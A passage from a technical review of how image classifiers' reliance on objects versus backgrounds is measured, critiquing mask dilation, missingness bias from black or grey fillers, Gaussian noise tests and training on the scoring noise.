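But the margin makes only one of the two accuracies more reliable. Noise outside the widened mask rarely touches the object, so the errors it causes are stronger evidence that a network uses the background. Noise inside the mask now covers a broad strip of background as well as the object, so the errors it causes are weaker evidence that the network uses the object. Widening the mask also tends to raise core accuracy, which is measured with noise outside the mask, because less of the photograph gets noise. It tends to lower spurious accuracy, which is measured with noise inside the mask, because more of the photograph gets noise. Both changes increase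 the gap, so networks look more focused on the object than they are. This bias should be largest for networks that rely on things touching the object.

Singla and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing training, that dilation favours spurious features near core ones. They therefore use undilated masks to train networks to ignore non-core regions. But they still score the trained networks with dilated masks, so learning to ignore the strip next to the object does not improve a network's score.

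One alternative is to leave the strip clean in both halves of the test. Doubtful pixels would then affect neither accuracy, but the network would always keep some clean context.

### Non-core is not the same as spurious

The 2022 test covers 985 classes. It includes 342 of the 357 classes with a labelled spurious feature and excludes the other 15 because they have no core mask. The remaining 643 classes in the test, about two thirds of the total, have no known spurious feature, so the noise outside the core mask falls on sky, walls, other objects and any parts of the main object that the mask missed.

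Noise outside the widened core mask can also reach unlabelled spurious features, but much of the area it covers has no particular connection to the class, which changes what the score measures. Singla and colleagues' measurements support only the claim that, compared with convolutional networks, transformers lose relatively more accuracy from noise outside this mask than from noise inside it. That is narrower than their conclusion that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features.

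The non-core region can also contain things that mislead a network. Four of the 42 networks were more accurate with noise in that region than on clean photographs, and EfficientNet-B4 gained 4.0 points. Some photographs may contain a second object that leads the network to predict another label, and the noise may weaken that effect. If so, a small overall drop in accuracy could hide real reliance on context, because the gains from obscuring misleading objects would partly offset the errors from obscuring useful cues.

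The 15 missing classes are a small but unusual part of the dataset. In *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had people outline the objects in these classes, which include skis, snorkels, balance beams and hockey pucks. Many are small, thin or far from the centre. The usual resizing and cropping cuts some of them out of the photograph, leaving no core region to mask. A 7 by 7 grid is also too coarse for such objects. A heat map that covers a ski also covers a good deal of snow, which may be one reason workers judged every feature of these classes spurious.

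After the researchers fitted each network with a new final layer, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small transformer, had relative sensitivity scores of −0.18 and −0.19 on these classes with the hand-drawn masks. A negative score means noise on the background does more damage than noise on the object. The scores are negative partly because a small object receives less noise in total. Leaving these classes out makes networks look less dependent on context, though 15 classes in 1,000 can't shift an average by much.

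### Masks drawn by people

Hand-drawn outlines remove the problem of the grid, but they have errors of their own. To work on RIVAL10's outlines, crowd workers had to draw five with an average overlap of at least 0.7 with the reference. On later checks they averaged 0.745, which for two regions of equal size puts about 15% of each outside the other. (The precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.84 that Moayeri and colleagues also report concern whether workers noticed an attribute, not how well they outlined it.)

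The masks in the noise test are probably more accurate than the 0.745 suggests. That figure comes from outlines of attributes, many of them small, while the test uses outlines of whole objects. The same outlining error lowers the overlap more for a small shape. An outline 2 pixels too wide on every side has an overlap of 0.78 for a wheel 30 pixels across (treated as a square), but 0.92 for an object 100 pixels across.

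For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri and colleagues set a pass mark of 0.65 on the checks, and workers averaged 0.76. Five workers outlined the object in each of the 750 validation images, and a pixel counted as part of the object if most of the five included it. Most outlines agreed closely with the combined one, but a few barely overlapped with it. With only one outline per image, those mistakes would have stayed in the dataset.

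More accurate object outlines do not show which part of the background matters. RIVAL10 has no masks for water or branches, so Moayeri and colleagues had to use saliency maps to find that networks use water as a cue in photographs of ships and twigs in photographs of birds. Salient ImageNet's original spurious masks do mark particular cues, but their edges are rough. The 2022 test merges everything outside the core mask, so it no longer isolates particular cues, and it still has the rough edges.

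### Masks from segmentation models

Cost was the main reason for using activation maps in 2021, but it is much less of an obstacle now that segmentation models can outline an object automatically, in some cases given only its name. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used one such model, GroundedSAM, to separate foreground from background in ImageNet photographs. They compared its masks with existing reference masks for 12,419 photographs from 919 classes and found an average overlap of 0.93. If the two regions are the same size, about 4% of each lies outside the other. This is far better than a 7 by 7 grid can achieve for most objects. It is also better than the crowd workers' averages, although those came from different images and often from smaller shapes.

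*Corner Cases* compares ImageNet's bounding boxes with boxes from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description. The average overlap is 0.87, but it is below 0.8 in 139 classes. For a claim about a single class, that class's overlap matters more than the average. To filter out unreliable masks, *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of dog breeds and their surroundings, locates each dog with DINO-X, outlines it with SAM 2.1, and keeps only the cases where the two models agree. This catches many mistakes, but it can also remove photographs where the dog is hard to see, which may be the ones where a classifier depends most on the background.

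The segmentation prompt also affects what the mask covers. Agarwal and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM with the class name and "foreground objects" so that other prominent objects, such as a bucket, would count as foreground. They then attributed only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet to the background. If CLIP misclassifies an image because of the bucket, that error counts as foreground-driven, even though the bucket is not part of the labeled object. A noise test with these masks would likewise treat the bucket as a core feature.

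Even a perfectly accurate mask carries information in its shape. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) points out that blacking out a jaguar exactly along its outline leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, and a network can still infer the animal's pose from it. A sharp-edged patch of noise has a recognisable shape too. Some margin is therefore useful even when the mask is accurate, but it can be narrower than the one in Salient ImageNet. *Corner Cases* widens its automatic masks with a 15-pixel window, which adds about 7 pixels on each side, before filling in the background.

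Text prompts could also supply the masks that RIVAL10 lacks. A researcher could prompt for "water" or "bird feeder" and add noise to that region alone, using a mask with much cleaner edges than an activation map. This would first require a list of cues for each class. Neuhaus and colleagues provide one for 100 ImageNet classes, and *SpurLens* (2025) describes an automatic way to find such cues for language models that accept images. Text prompts would work best for cues with a name and a clear edge, and would still give no usable mask for fog, lighting or camera angle.

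## What happens when a region is blacked out or filled in

Once researchers have an accurate mask, they must decide what to put inside it. Black or grey paint removes the duck or the water completely, but it produces unfamiliar images. Singla and Feizi used Gaussian noise to avoid this problem, and later experiments suggest their concern was justified, at least for convolutional networks.

### Why a network needs something in the gap

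A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so every pixel needs a value, and no value makes the network ignore that pixel. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) explains that people often choose black because an input of zero adds nothing in a simple model. That reasoning fails if the network's layers add constants, or if only part of the image is black.

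A vision transformer doesn't need a filler in place of a removed region. It cuts a photograph into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. At that patch size, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Later layers accept any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete those for the unwanted region and run the network on the rest.

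### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues used this difference to measure how much harm black pixels do. They blacked out patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped the matching tokens for ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. Both networks were trained on ImageNet with only random crops and flips, so their training images had no missing pieces. The researchers removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs at random, most salient first, or least salient first. For both networks, they ranked the patches by salience using a standard ResNet-50's saliency map.

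When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Black squares scattered over a photograph look a little like a crossword, and the network seems to have responded to that pattern. ViT-S still predicted all the classes about equally often.

This is missingness bias: errors that come from the filler itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They compare how often the model predicts each class c on masked images, p′(c), and on clean ones, p(c):

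missingness bias = Σ p′(c) × log( p′(c) / p(c) ), summed over all classes

If a model labels half of a set of clean brain scans as healthy but 90% of the masked scans as healthy, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Identical shares give 0, so the measure misses errors that cancel out. The model would score 0 even if it swapped "healthy" and "tumour" on every masked scan. Jain and colleagues tracked the entropy of the predictions, which is highest when a model predicts every class equally often. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the two measures carry the same information, because the divergence equals log 1000 minus the entropy.

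On individual photographs, ResNet-50's predictions soon changed even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black (49 patches), its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When ViT-S's prediction changed, the new class still tended to be related to the old one. In one example, ViT-S relabeled a flatworm as a sea slug, while ResNet-50 labeled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

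Another of their experiments casts more doubt on masking tests. LIME estimates how much each patch matters to a prediction by switching off many random combinations of patches. Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50, then repeated the test using LIME rankings from a second ResNet-50 and from ViT-S, and a random ranking. ResNet-50's predictions flipped at about the same rate under all four rankings, including the random one. When patches were removed from ViT-S by dropping their tokens, its predictions changed fastest under its own ranking and very little under the random one.

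LIME works by blacking out patches, so its ranking for ResNet-50 may have been poor to begin with. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight filler colours, the top patches for ResNet-50 agreed little more than randomly chosen patches would. The filler is the source of the problem whether or not LIME's ranking was poor.

Reliance tests usually mask one connected region, which probably causes less bias than masking scattered squares. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches. In a test closer to a reliance test, they trained a ResNet and a transformer to list the objects in photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and then removed the people from 21,634 of them. The ResNet's list of the other objects changed more than the transformer's. This result is harder to interpret than the crossword puzzles, because a network might use a person as evidence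 for a skateboard, in which case its list should change. The ResNet may do this more than the transformer.

### Other fillers and other networks

Jain and colleagues also filled the region with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image, or a random colour for each pixel, and got much the same results as with black. Blurring the region caused less bias, but people could still roughly make out the class of a fully blurred photograph, so blur also removes less information. The convolutional networks ResNet-18, VGG-16 and InceptionV3 showed the bias too. Adversarial training did not prevent it either, since a robust ResNet-50 was also biased.

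ViT-S coped much better than ResNet-50 even when it was given black pixels instead of having tokens dropped, although dropping tokens worked better still. The difference probably comes from how the two architectures spread information. In a ResNet, filters combine each position with its neighbours at every layer, so the hard edge of a black square alters the responses to the intact region around it, and the disturbance travels further with each layer. A transformer first turns each patch into a token separately, and later layers can then give the black tokens little weight. Some of the advantage in this experiment may come from the squares fitting the transformer's patches exactly, which an object-shaped mask would not do.

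Blacking out a region can make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose a ResNet and a transformer rely equally on water. If a researcher paints the water black, the ResNet will probably lose more accuracy and appear to rely on water more.

Blacking out parts of an image can also bias a transformer's predictions. Sridhar and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 to detect brain tumours and then blacked out patches of the scans. Its predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible, and even when the researchers left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, uncovered.

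### A hole in the shape of the object

The shape of a masked region can also reveal what it covers, as with the jaguar-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this effect by using saliency methods to mark the most important pixels in CIFAR-10 images, then training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixels from the photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

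Their explanation uses *mutual information*, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A tells you about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling:

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The information a filled image reveals about the class equals what the image reveals to someone who already knows the mask, plus what the mask reveals by itself, minus what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled image. A researcher wants to measure only the first of these three terms. When the fill is a fixed colour, anyone can work out the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. Rong and colleagues checked this with a small network, which distinguished filled pixels from original ones almost without error.

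The 80% figure does not carry over directly to reliance tests. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks, so it could learn what the shapes meant, whereas most reliance tests use a network that has never seen a mask. But networks can recognise some outlines without this training. *Layer masking*, a counterpart to dropping tokens, suppresses a region's influence inside a convolutional network. According to *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), hiding objects this way gives lower average accuracy than painting them black or grey. The difference is large for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive outlines, presumably because networks recognise the shape of the painted area.

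When the object is hidden, missingness bias lowers accuracy and makes the network look more dependent on the object, while leakage raises accuracy and makes it look less dependent. The two effects can partly cancel in a single accuracy figure.

*Hard ImageNet*, a dataset of 15 classes with unusually strong spurious cues, shows how much the choice of filler can matter. Moayeri and colleagues hid the object in three ways and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, each with a new final layer for the 15 classes.

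| How they hid the object | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | DeiT-S accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not hidden | 94.25 | 96.79 |
| Grey paint within its outline | 75.94 | 84.22 |
| Grey paint over its bounding box | 69.39 | 80.48 |
| Bounding box covered with a neighbouring piece of the image | 67.38 | 81.15 |

ResNet-50 loses 18 points when grey paint follows the object's outline and 25 when it fills the whole bounding box. This gap would appear if the outline's shape still gave the network information about the object, but the box also hides more of the surroundings, so some of the extra loss may come from missing context. Filling the region with a neighbouring piece of the image avoids grey paint but adds background, such as extra snow around a ski, which could help a network that relies on snow.

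The method also changes the gap between the two networks. ResNet-50 loses 5.7 points more than DeiT-S with the grey outline and 11.2 points more with the neighbouring piece, so a researcher who used only one method could misjudge the gap by a factor of two.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that all these altered images are out of distribution, but their main finding holds up fairly well because it concerns correct answers. Without the new final layer, DeiT-S has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it still names the hidden object's class more than half the time with every method. Missingness bias can explain why a network gets a masked image wrong, but it doesn't explain well why a network picks the right class out of 1,000. Leakage could explain some of the correct answers, but the neighbouring piece leaves no clean silhouette and the result holds there too, so the network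 must be getting much of its information from the surroundings.

### Grey backgrounds in RIVAL10

In the RIVAL10 study, Moayeri and colleagues greyed out everything except the object. Accuracy fell most for robust ResNets and for SimCLR, a ResNet that learned its features without labels, while transformers did well.

Jain and colleagues found missingness bias in a robust ResNet-50 too, so some of the fall in robust ResNets' performance may be a response to the grey fill rather than to the loss of the background. Both this test and the noise test are consistent with heavy reliance on backgrounds, but their agreement is weaker evidence of it than it seems if robust ResNets are more easily disturbed by any change around the object.

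In a second experiment, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer on images with grey backgrounds. If the problem had been only in the old final layer, the new one should have restored accuracy, since the object was fully visible. Accuracy recovered only in the transformers. In the other networks, either the grey surroundings had disrupted the features that normally describe the object, or those features never described the object well enough. Moayeri and colleagues favour the first explanation, that changing one region disturbs how a ResNet processes the others. This fits what Jain and colleagues saw with black patches.

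Small grey patches did much less harm. When Moayeri and colleagues greyed out single attributes, such as a beak or wheels, most networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The largest average loss, for ResNets trained with CLIP, was about 3.5 points. They conclude that these attributes matter little to the networks, although a bird with its beak hidden can still be identified by its wings and feathers. A modest grey patch therefore need not confuse a network, at least in a task with ten fairly distinct classes.

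### What each remedy costs

**Dropping tokens** removes a region without any filler, and Jain and colleagues have evidence that a transformer handles the missing tokens well. They trained a second ViT-S with half the tokens missing at random, and it behaved much like the original when they removed patches. If the original network handled missing tokens poorly, this training should have changed its behaviour more.

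Kang and colleagues use the method to look for spurious cues in transformers. They delete one of the 196 tokens at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average fall for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 indicates that the surroundings matter more. A second version compares the largest falls instead of the averages. But deleting single tokens could miss a cue that fills much of the photograph. If water covers 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, so the prediction may hardly change even if the network depends on water.

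Dropping tokens is also imprecise, because Jain and colleagues drop every token that the mask touches and so remove somewhat more than the mask covers. The remaining tokens still encode their positions, so a rough outline of the missing object survives. The method also works only for transformers, so it cannot provide the common test needed to rank a ResNet against a transformer.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining models on masked images so that such images would no longer be unfamiliar, and called the method "remove and retrain". It works for ResNets. After Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out at random, it kept its predictions for much longer as they removed patches, and LIME's ranking for that network now beat a random one.

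Retraining a network on masked images produces a different network, so testing it doesn't directly show whether the original ResNet-50 relies on water. The change in training could easily alter which cues the network uses, because water becomes more useful for classification when the duck is often hidden. Retraining also takes time (about 20 hours on four graphics processors for this ResNet-50), and the network can learn to predict the class from the shapes of the masks. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids this last problem by using random training masks that are unrelated to the image or its class. The same retrained network can then be used to compare many saliency methods.

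A generative model can fill the region with plausible content, so that the image looks like an ordinary photograph. Sridhar and colleagues warn that such methods are often complex and can introduce artefacts. In a reliance test, the new content may also act as a cue. If the generative model replaces the water around a duck with grass, a fall in accuracy could come from losing the water or from gaining the grass. The generative model might also fill the region with water again, which would leave the original cue in place.

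Rong and colleagues use a simpler filler. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four nearest and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and add a little noise. When several neighbours are missing too, they solve for all of them together. This is meant to make the mask hard to see, and it largely does. They ranked eight saliency methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filler. The new filler made retraining almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal.

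Filling in masked pixels with an average of their neighbours hides the mask well, partly because it restores some of the removed information. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the average is often close to the original value. If a whole object such as a duck were removed, there would be few original neighbours to average, and the fill would be a smooth blob that is easy to spot.

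**Correcting the output.** Sridhar and colleagues leave both the image and the network alone and adjust the class scores. If z is the list of scores for a masked image, they replace it with

Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the network's own prediction on the clean one. Fitting takes seconds, and because the problem is convex, it has no inferior local solutions to get stuck in. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking, such as 10% or 20% of the image.

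On eight medical datasets, three of them with images, the correction often reduced missingness bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. On one of the imaging datasets, the divergence was 0.170 with no correction, 0.150 when the transformer ignored the masked patches, and 0.009 with the corrected scores. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. The comparison with retraining somewhat favours the correction, because it used a separate correction for each level of masking but only one retrained network. A single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining.

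Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the output, whereas others had treated it as a flaw deep in the network's representation. This is persuasive for their own networks, because a linear adjustment can't recover information that the scores have lost. If the adjustment restores correct predictions, the scores must still have contained information about the visible regions.

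The RIVAL10 experiment gives reason to doubt that this holds for ResNets. A network's scores are a linear function of its features, so any correction of the form Wz + b is equivalent to choosing a new final layer. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer directly on images with grey backgrounds, which allowed at least as wide a range of corrections. This still failed to restore the ResNets' accuracy, so the damage in those networks seems to reach the features. The two results are compatible because Sridhar and colleagues used only a transformer for their images. They note that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model, and that nobody knows how it varies with the architecture and the variety of the images.

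ImageNet would be a harder case for the method. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. The correction could also hide the reliance that a test is meant to detect. It learns to recover the original answer from whatever remains visible, so if ducks usually appear on water, it may learn to give the water more weight when part of the duck is missing.

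## What noise adds to an image besides removing a feature

Gaussian noise disturbs the original pixels but leaves them in place, so it needs no filler. Singla and Feizi preferred it to blacking out a region because cameras produce similar noise and the content stays visible. Moayeri and colleagues also chose it to preserve content. Some earlier work treated noise as a way to delete a region. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) edited the important region of each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, noise or blur, and all three quickly lowered a network's scores.

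The added noise differs from camera noise in both strength and extent. If black is 0 and white is 1, a standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps between them, far more than a camera adds in good light. Camera noise also affects the whole photograph, while the test adds noise to one region and leaves the region next to it clean. ImageNet probably contains few photographs like that, so using noise reduces the out-of-distribution problem but does not remove it.

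Noise can also change a region's average colour. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Moayeri and colleagues cut off anything outside that range. In a pure white area, only the noise that darkens pixels has an effect, and at σ = 0.25 the area becomes about 0.10 darker on average. Snow behind a skier, for example, turns slightly grey. Singla and Feizi's formula has no cut-off, but their figures suggest that they used one. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.45 should multiply the total noise by 1.8, but for the five drake features it rose by a factor of only 1.62 to 1.66.

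### A network that ignores the background and fails the test

Inferring reliance from accuracy depends on Singla and colleagues' principle that noise in a region the model does not use should have no effect. A toy network provides a counterexample. Suppose the network divides a photograph into 49 cells, like the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, and scores each class by averaging one detector's response over all the cells. A duck fills 10 cells. The duck detector responds with 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, and no other detector responds to the clean photograph.

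duck score = (10 × 1) / 49 = 0.204

If we add noise to the other 39 cells, its grain might make a detector for a rough-textured class, such as "doormat", respond with 0.3 in each.

doormat score = (39 × 0.3) / 49 = 0.239

After noise is added to the background of the duck image, the network predicts "doormat". The clean background contributed nothing to the duck score, and replacing the water with grass would not have changed the original prediction, but the test would still count this error as reliance on the background.

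Noise on the duck itself does less harm. If it lowers the duck detector's response to 0.8 and raises the doormat detector's to 0.3 in the same 10 cells, the scores are 0.163 and 0.061, and the network still predicts "duck". If every photograph gave the same predictions as this one, core accuracy would be 0% and spurious accuracy 100%, which one would also expect from a network that relies only on backgrounds.

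The claim that a network relies on water means that the network uses what the clean region shows. Someone could defend the principle by reading "use" more broadly, so that a network uses the background pixels whenever changing them changes its output. But the principle is then true by definition, and a fall in accuracy shows only that a noisy background can disturb the network.

In the toy network, with the same responses, a duck that fills 12 cells is still classified correctly under the noise and one that fills 11 is not. This dependence on size weakens the comparison of drakes with black swans, which seemed to show that noise in the water did not by itself explain the errors on drakes. If swans fill more of the frame than drakes, a network that ignores water could produce the same contrast. Object size could also explain the results for neuron 1797, which probably detects flowers. Noise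 on its region lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.1 points on admiral butterflies, 18.5 on sulphur butterflies and 40.0 on bees. The network may depend on flowers most for bees, or bees may just be the smallest in the frame. Comparing photographs in which the animals are the same size would help to distinguish these explanations.

The wrong labels could also help show whether the errors come from the added grain or the loss of the water. If the grain causes them, the network should mostly predict a few rough-textured classes, much as black squares led Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 to predict "crossword puzzle". If the loss of the water causes them, the network should more often confuse the drake with birds that live elsewhere.

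Noise sometimes raises accuracy, even when it covers part of the object. For the titi, a small monkey, noise on a core feature at σ = 0.4 raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 12.3 points, or 8 photographs out of 65. For "projectile", such noise at σ = 0.25 raised it by 9.2 points. The network classifies fewer than 60% of clean photographs correctly in each class, so there were many errors to correct. As with noise on the background, the noise may have hidden something misleading, or its grain may have favoured the right class, and it isn't possible to tell which from accuracy alone.

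### How the disturbance spreads

Real networks are more complicated than the toy, but they offer at least as many routes from a noisy background to the prediction.

Pooling is the first way noise can affect the output. A ResNet-50 ends by averaging each neuron's response over its 49 cells, so a weak response to grain counts for more when the grain covers a large area. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in a well-known 2019 experiment that used images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. The texture covered the background as well as the object. They argue that averaging over positions gave the texture extra weight and made convolutional networks look more biased towards texture than they are.

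Like black patches, noise can also change the responses in the cells that cover the duck, because neighbouring cells depend on overlapping areas of the image. In a ResNet-50, these areas are large enough to span the whole photograph, although distant pixels usually have little influence.

Normalization layers in standard ResNets rescale activations during testing with fixed averages from training, so they do not carry noise from one position to another. Noisy activations may still fall outside the range for which those averages were suitable. EfficientNets, by contrast, have a component that averages each channel over the whole image and uses the result to strengthen or weaken that channel everywhere, so a noisy background can weaken a channel that describes the object.

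In a transformer, attention lets distant patches affect one another. Each token takes a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose 40 tokens show the object and 156 show the background, with attention scores of 2 and 0. A token's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, so the object receives 65% of the total weight. If noise raises the background scores to 1, the object's share falls to 41%, even though none of its pixels have changed. Noise could just as well lower the background scores, which would increase the object's share.

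Moayeri and colleagues' experiment with grey backgrounds suggests that disturbance spreads further in ResNets than in transformers, since a new final layer restored accuracy only in the transformers. Noise may spread differently from flat grey. One could estimate its effect by adding it to photographs of objects against plain backdrops, which contain little information for the noise to remove.

### Larger regions receive more noise

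A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Adding independent, zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ to n of those values gives the noise an L2 norm of about σ√n before any clipping. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a norm of about 87 on a background that fills 80% of the photograph and about 43 on an object that fills the rest. The object would need a σ of 0.5 for the two norms to match.

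Both original papers checked whether region size matters. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their noise tests on RIVAL10 with noise of equal norm on the object and the background, at eight levels from 25 to 200. They describe the trends as nearly identical. The differences between classes shrank slightly, and for the DeiT transformers, the results for birds became similar to those for ships. This is a good answer to the objection about region size for comparisons between groups of models.

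Singla and Feizi's check gives more mixed results. It covers 15 of the 34 classes in which noise in a spurious feature had lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in a core one. With the total noise made roughly equal, the spurious feature still causes the larger drop in 11 of the 15, and the gap exceeds 20 points in seven. The four exceptions are all birds: the bulbul, the house finch, the coucal and the jacamar. The bulbul is an exception by a single photograph. The house finch result may be a misprint, because the appendix gives the same loss of 60.0 points for its core and spurious features. These 15 classes began as some of the clearest cases, and about half of them no longer meet the original 20-point standard.

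The toy network shows why equal norms are not neutral either. The effect of noise there depends on the summed response, which grows with the number of noisy cells. The background has 3.9 times as many cells as the duck, but at the same σ its noise has a norm only about twice as large, so doubling σ on the duck would roughly equalize the norms. If that also doubled the doormat detector's response there to 0.6 per cell, the noise would add 6 units across the duck's 10 cells, compared with 11.7 across the background.

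### Features that survive the noise

Noise can also make a network look less reliant on the background than it is. If the water is still recognisable under the noise, the network can keep using it and lose no accuracy. By Singla and colleagues' principle, a fall in accuracy implies that the network uses the region, but the absence of a fall doesn't imply that the network ignores it.

The transformer DeiT-B/16 loses 1.1 points when noise covers everything outside the widened core mask and only 4.1 points when noise covers the object, while ResNet-50 loses 7.8 and 34.6 points. Few people would conclude from the 4.1-point loss that DeiT-B/16 barely uses objects, and the 1.1-point loss is equally weak evidence that it barely uses backgrounds.

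Independent noise averages out over large areas, so broad cues survive it better than fine ones. At σ = 0.25, the average of one colour channel over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels has a noise standard deviation of 0.25 / √256, or about 0.016, which is 4 steps out of 255. A network that recognises water as a broad area of blue keeps almost all of its evidence, while one that recognises water by its ripples may lose most of it. The test is therefore likely to underestimate reliance on colour and coarse layout compared with reliance on fine detail.

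Burgert and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring what a corruption removes before drawing conclusions from it. They applied several transformations to 800 ImageNet photographs and scored the results for texture and shape. The texture score combines two measures of fine variation, and the shape score combines two measures of how well the edges match the original. Both scores are relative to the unaltered photograph, which scores 1.

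| Transformation | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter (smooths surfaces, keeps edges) | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffling 36 patches | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating 36 patches | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The comparison does not include Gaussian noise, but independent noise increases fine variation, so by these measures it would usually add texture to a region. This is consistent with the toy network, where the grain activated a detector for a textured class.

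Burgert and colleagues used the bilateral filter and patch shuffling to test which features networks rely on. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they suppressed texture and 28% when they suppressed local shape. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Their transformations cover the whole image, so the results do not separate objects from backgrounds. Researchers could apply the same transformations inside a mask and report how much of each kind of information remains. Wang and colleagues have already blurred regions and rotated patches within them.

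Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these transformations only partly suppress the features they target, and that shuffling adds blocky edges, which may affect a network independently of the lost shape. They also tested a second ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe, and it kept 62% of its accuracy after shuffling. That network may rely less on local shape. Burgert and colleagues also raise the possibility that it had become used to similar damage, since modern recipes often alter the training images, for instance by blanking out squares.

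### Training on the noise used for scoring

The same ambiguity is much harder to avoid when researchers deliberately train a network on the corruption used in the test. Singla and colleagues did this in *Core Risk Minimization*, a method meant to make networks rely on core features. It replaces the clean photographs of ordinary training with photographs that have Gaussian noise outside the core mask, and minimises the average error on those. The same kind of noise is used to measure core accuracy.

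They also tried a gradient penalty, which does not add noise. It trains the network so that small changes to non-core pixels affect the error less. They trained ResNet-50s with noise, with the penalty and with both, four times each.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Core accuracy (%) | Spurious accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4 ± 0.7 | 52.0 ± 2.0 | 12.1 ± 1.8 |
| Noise | 73.7 ± 0.7 | 59.2 ± 6.4 | 11.5 ± 5.7 |
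| Gradient penalty | 75.1 ± 0.1 | 54.4 ± 1.7 | 12.4 ± 2.4 |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 75.0 ± 0.2 | 63.9 ± 2.9 | 9.0 ± 3.0 |

The combined method raises core accuracy by 11.8 points, well beyond the spread between runs. Noise alone raises it by 7.2 points, but with a spread of 6.4 points. The penalty alone raises it by 2.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with four runs. So the only clear improvement comes from networks trained on the noise used in the test. These networks may have learned to tolerate noisy backgrounds while still relying on clean ones.

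If the combined method had taught the network to tolerate noise in general, accuracy should also have risen when the noise was on the object. Instead it fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, so the network must have learned something specific to the non-core region. It may have learned to ignore that region, as Singla and colleagues intended, or to find the grainy part of a photograph and discount it. The second habit would be useless on an ordinary photograph, which has no grainy part.

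Singla and colleagues report results that suggest the second explanation. Their networks overfitted to the noise in the non-core regions and became less accurate on clean photographs. The researchers got a better balance by leaving the noise out of randomly chosen batches, for example half of them. If a network had learned to ignore those regions, noise in them would not affect its performance.

The masks could also reveal an image's class. Singla and colleagues build each mask from the neurons that workers labelled core for the image's true class, so the pattern of the noise depends on the label. Rong and colleagues' ResNet-18 learned to classify images from the shapes of masks alone, and a network trained with this noise could learn to do something similar. The soft, coarse masks in Salient ImageNet probably reveal less, but core accuracy does not measure the size of this effect.

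Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove that training with random noise can leave a model dependent on irrelevant inputs. Their example is a linear model with D irrelevant inputs, each an exact copy of the answer in the training data, and one relevant input, which equals the answer plus an error with variance 1/K. After training with noise on the irrelevant inputs, the weights are

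relevant input: K / (D + K)

all irrelevant inputs together: D / (D + K)

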